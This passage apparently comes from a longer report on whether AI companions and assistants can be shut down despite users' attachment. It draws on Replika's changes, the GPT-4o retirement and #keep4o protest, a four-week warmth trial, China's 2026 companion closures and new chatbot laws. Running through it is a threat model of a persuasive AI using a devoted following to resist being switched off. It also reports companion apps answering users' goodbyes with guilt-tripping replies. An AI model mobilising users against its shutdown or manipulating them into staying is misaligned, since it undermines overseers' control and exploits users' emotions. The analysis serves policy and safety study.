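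An AI with a large movement behind it, as in the cocoon scenario, would be safe from this off switch only if companies and governments were afraid to use it. Nobody has tested whether they would be. But companies have withdrawn or altered AI companions several times, once because of new government rules, and users have protested. These users were defending a product they liked, not a cause an AI had recruited them to, so their reactions give an idea of how much resistance attachment produces by itself.

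### How many people are attached to an AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, sampled to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so 8% would be more than four million people.

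The question was broad enough that someone who had once asked a chatbot for comfort after a bad day could have answered yes. Most people who answered yes had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and few had used a companion app. If a government closed every companion app, most of this contact would therefore continue.

Use is more common among young people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers talk to AI companions at least a few times a month. In a 2025 survey of 8,500 Chinese minors, more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

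### Replika changes its companions

The companion app Replika has upset its users more than once. In December 2020, an update erased the history users had built up with their companions. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), a study of posts on a Replika forum, describes their response more as grief than as inconvenience. Users wrote of lost progress and would have to rebuild the intimacy gradually, as people do after losing a human partner's trust.

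In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, from its companions worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the abrupt change as a natural experiment. It attributes users' distress to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that a different companion has replaced the one they knew. On this view, an update can lead to mourning and worse mental health even though the app still works. In March, the company restored the old version for users who had signed up before February.

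Replika's users could still talk to their companions throughout, so the company changed the contact without cutting it. A company could similarly remove a persuasive AI's political messages and keep the friendship unchanged. That might provoke less resistance than closing the service, but Replika's experience suggests that users would notice if the change affected something they valued.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

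OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users were furious, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers.

Some users objected to GPT-4o's removal for practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. One called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others objected to losing the choice of which model to use, or missed GPT-4o's personality. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users had treated it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and found its successors "cold"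 and "soulless".

Even after GPT-4o returned, OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and this time it went ahead, on 13 February. The protest may have helped keep the model available for another six months.

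For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users. More people must have protested, since Wu left out replies and reposts, and people also complained elsewhere. But the average of ten posts per account suggests that a small and very committed group produced much of the protest.

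About 48% of the posts that Wu could interpret contained a specific demand. In 46% of these, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted it to keep or restore GPT-4o. In about a fifth, they asked for more control over which model they used, and in a similar share they objected to changes in how the model behaved. In only 1% did they want compensation or another specific remedy. Where people gave a reason for keeping the model, the most common was trust and the continuity of a relationship, which appeared in 37% of those posts.

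These figures are provisional. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to classify the posts. A human researcher has so far checked a sample of 200 posts, and only the classification of the reasons people gave.

Most of this was a consumer protest, but about 12% of the posts with a demand concerned the rights or welfare of users, people in general or AI. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher who considered the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That could happen even if the model had no wish to survive and had never asked for help.

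Little is known about what became of the attachment. Posting peaked around the final retirement and then gradually declined, but Wu's data end six weeks later. Some people may have stopped caring, and others may have given up on changing OpenAI's mind or become attached to another model. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, so few people were using the hashtag to plan a move.

### How four weeks of contact affects a goodbye

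The people who protest about losing a model are the ones who liked it most, so their posts cannot show how attached an ordinary user would become. Kirk and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 2,028 participants to different versions of an AI. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model to make it warmer or colder. At the warm end, it joked, talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the relationship. At the cold end, it was formal and avoided all this. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, with an AI that could or could not draw on their earlier conversations.

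The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the AI | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

People found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily access. Attachment can therefore grow while the conversations become less enjoyable, so boredom may protect people less than one might hope.

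Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment without relying on self-reports. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

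Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. The coldest version also had a high rate of goodbyes, so there was no clear overall difference between warm and cold. People who said goodbye to the coldest version were much more likely to feel worse afterwards, though only 16% of them did. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

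About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that the warm versions produced one more such case than the cold versions for every 23 people, or one for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters. A month of conversations with a warm AI had no detectable benefit for people's mental health or social lives.

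These effects were modest, but participants spent at most about three and a half hours with the AI over four weeks, a tiny fraction of the time Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT. Long-term users might be much more distressed, but the trial cannot show by how much, or how long the sadness lasted once the AI had gone. The trial did not measure loyalty, but the change in beliefs about consciousness is relevant because people who think an AI can feel have a moral reason to object when someone switches it off. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief.

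### When the companion has no reason to leave

Human relationships often end because someone moves away, changes or dies. Knox and colleagues argue that AI companions lack such natural endings. Their paper proposes ways companions might cause harm but doesn't test these proposals. One of its examples is a Replika user who couldn't stop worrying about what would happen to the companion if they were no longer there to talk to it. Replika users have also described feeling guilty about deleting a companion or leaving it idle.

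Some companions add to this pressure. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis of popular companion apps in which users who said goodbye often received a manipulative reply. The companion might try to make them feel guilty, hint that they were about to miss something, or write as if they needed its permission to go. An app designed to keep people talking could learn to reply this way without any political purpose, but such replies would also make it harder to leave an AI that had a political purpose.

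The same paper suggests that designers could make endings easier by having a companion gradually become more independent of its user or reach the end of its story. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, found a partner and left home if their owners looked after them well, which gave children a happier ending than the pet's death. A company that had to withdraw a persuasive AI could use a similar farewell, provided it still controlled what the AI told people.

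### China closes the companions

A much larger withdrawal took place in China in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance told users of its chatbot Doubao on 3 July that their custom characters would go offline on the 15th, the day new national rules took effect. Alibaba made a similar announcement for its chatbot Qwen on 4 July. Tencent had removed custom characters from its chatbot Yuanbao in June.

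Doubao had 382 million monthly users by then, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). There is no recent count of its custom characters, but users had created more than 8 million by May 2024, when the app had less than a tenth as many users. Some of these characters were tutors or assistants rather than companions.

The government had banned services that induce emotional dependence, but it had not banned companions for adults. The companies chose to remove the feature. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an industry observer who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

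Many users were distraught. One woman, Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that people uninstalled the apps in protest, urged others to call the companies, and uploaded their old chats to other services to try to rebuild the relationship, but none of this brought the feature back.

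Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen, who had modelled a companion on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. After the closure she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and paid for a replacement on a third service. The replacement never felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back. Another user, a 24-year-old student, still credited her lost companion with teaching her that she was a worthy person. What she had learned outlasted the app, though one interview is weak evidence.

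The closures ended people's contact with particular companions but not with AI. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) says the operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen. If the lost companions had been promoting a cause, most of the new ones would presumably not have taken it up unprompted. But uploading an old chat history might carry the cause over to a new companion, as Allan Brooks's delusion carried over to other chatbots when journalists gave them part of his conversation.

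### What makes withdrawal easier

A few companies provide most of the AI that people use, so a government could deal with them instead of having to find and persuade thousands of separate propagandists. In China, three companies removed companions from some of the country's most popular chatbots within about two weeks.

Companies also usually keep a record of what their AI told each person. After withdrawing a persuasive AI, they could use these records to find the people it had misled and correct specific claims, much as the second AI did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. Deleting the records protects people's privacy, but it removes this option and destroys the best evidence of how the AI persuaded them. ByteDance set 15 October as the date for permanently deleting its users' data, and penalties under a new law in New York can include destroying data.

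Rival models make withdrawal less painful because people can get most of the same services elsewhere, but they help less when someone is attached to one particular AI. In 28% of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, users argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement.

### What stands in the way

The companies that have withdrawn companions so far could do so without losing their whole business. OpenAI had a newer model to offer, and the Chinese companies had other uses for their chatbots. A business that sold only companionship would have much more to lose, and might fight a closure in court or lobby against it. The owner might also want the persuasion to continue, in which case only an outsider would have a reason to shut the companion down.

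People's dependence on AI at work is a different kind of obstacle. If a popular assistant were shut down, businesses would lose a tool as well as an adviser, and they would object even if they had no interest in its opinions. A government could reduce the disruption by giving notice and having a replacement ready. But notice would give a persuasive AI time to organise its supporters. The two weeks' notice that OpenAI gave would have been ample for an AI that could talk to all its supporters every day.

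The Llama model in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is open-weight, which means that people can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines. Neither Meta nor a government could switch off such a copy remotely. The researchers showed that a small adjustment could turn the model into a more attached companion. Even compressed to half a byte each, its 70 billion numbers would take up about 35 gigabytes, which is too much for most home computers but manageable for an enthusiast with expensive equipment.

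Home copies would probably preserve a devoted core of users more than a mass following. Few people will set up their own server to keep talking to a chatbot when an easier one is available. Of the #keep4o posts containing a demand, only 3.5% included one for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. OpenAI had not released GPT-4o's weights, so users could not download the model. The devoted core could still go on persuading others by ordinary means.

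Users can also vote. The #keep4o campaign was too small to worry politicians, but the roughly four million British adults who use AI for companionship or support every week could decide a close election if enough of them cared about the same issue. They have no common cause now because they use different products for different reasons, but a single AI that they all talked to could give them one.

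So far, political pressure has mostly favoured restrictions, at least for children. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed strict rules on companion chatbots during her re-election campaign. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, also reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. The Chinese government, which does not face competitive elections, could act against the wishes of adults attached to their chatbots at little political risk.

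### Which rules would interrupt contact

China's rules deal most directly with leaving an AI companion. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies must provide a convenient way to end a conversation and must stop promptly when a user asks. That rules out the manipulative goodbyes that Knox and colleagues describe. Companies must also let users copy and delete their chat histories. If they close a service, they must give notice in advance where possible.

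Other provisions interrupt contact, though mostly gently. Companions must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use, and must warn anyone who shows signs of dependence. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to stop the service. That threat matters far more than the fines, which are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

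The right to copy a chat history could undermine a state's attempt to withdraw an AI companion. It lets unhappy users leave a company without losing years of conversation, but it also gives devoted users material to rebuild a companion that the state has just shut down.

American rules focus on children. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that those of nine other states would take effect in 2027. Most of these laws require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis. Reminding users that a companion is a machine may do little to weaken their attachment, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI and many became attached anyway.

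California and New York have since gone further. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's new laws for children include limits on chatbot sessions, which would interrupt constant contact directly. Some protections may also reach adults, because one of these laws, Adam's Law, requires companies to either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

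New York's new law on chatbot safety for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors, including companions that pretend to be human, and requires companies to check users' ages. Penalties can include shutting down the chatbot, so a violation involving children could end adults' contact with it too.

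A persuasive assistant for adults could avoid most of these restrictions. China's rules exclude work assistants, educational services and tools that answer factual questions, as long as they do not offer continuing emotional interaction. The trusted assistant that Barnes imagined would therefore probably not count as a companion. The rules ban companions from inciting people to overthrow the state or the socialist system, but this would not prevent a companion from promoting the government's own position.
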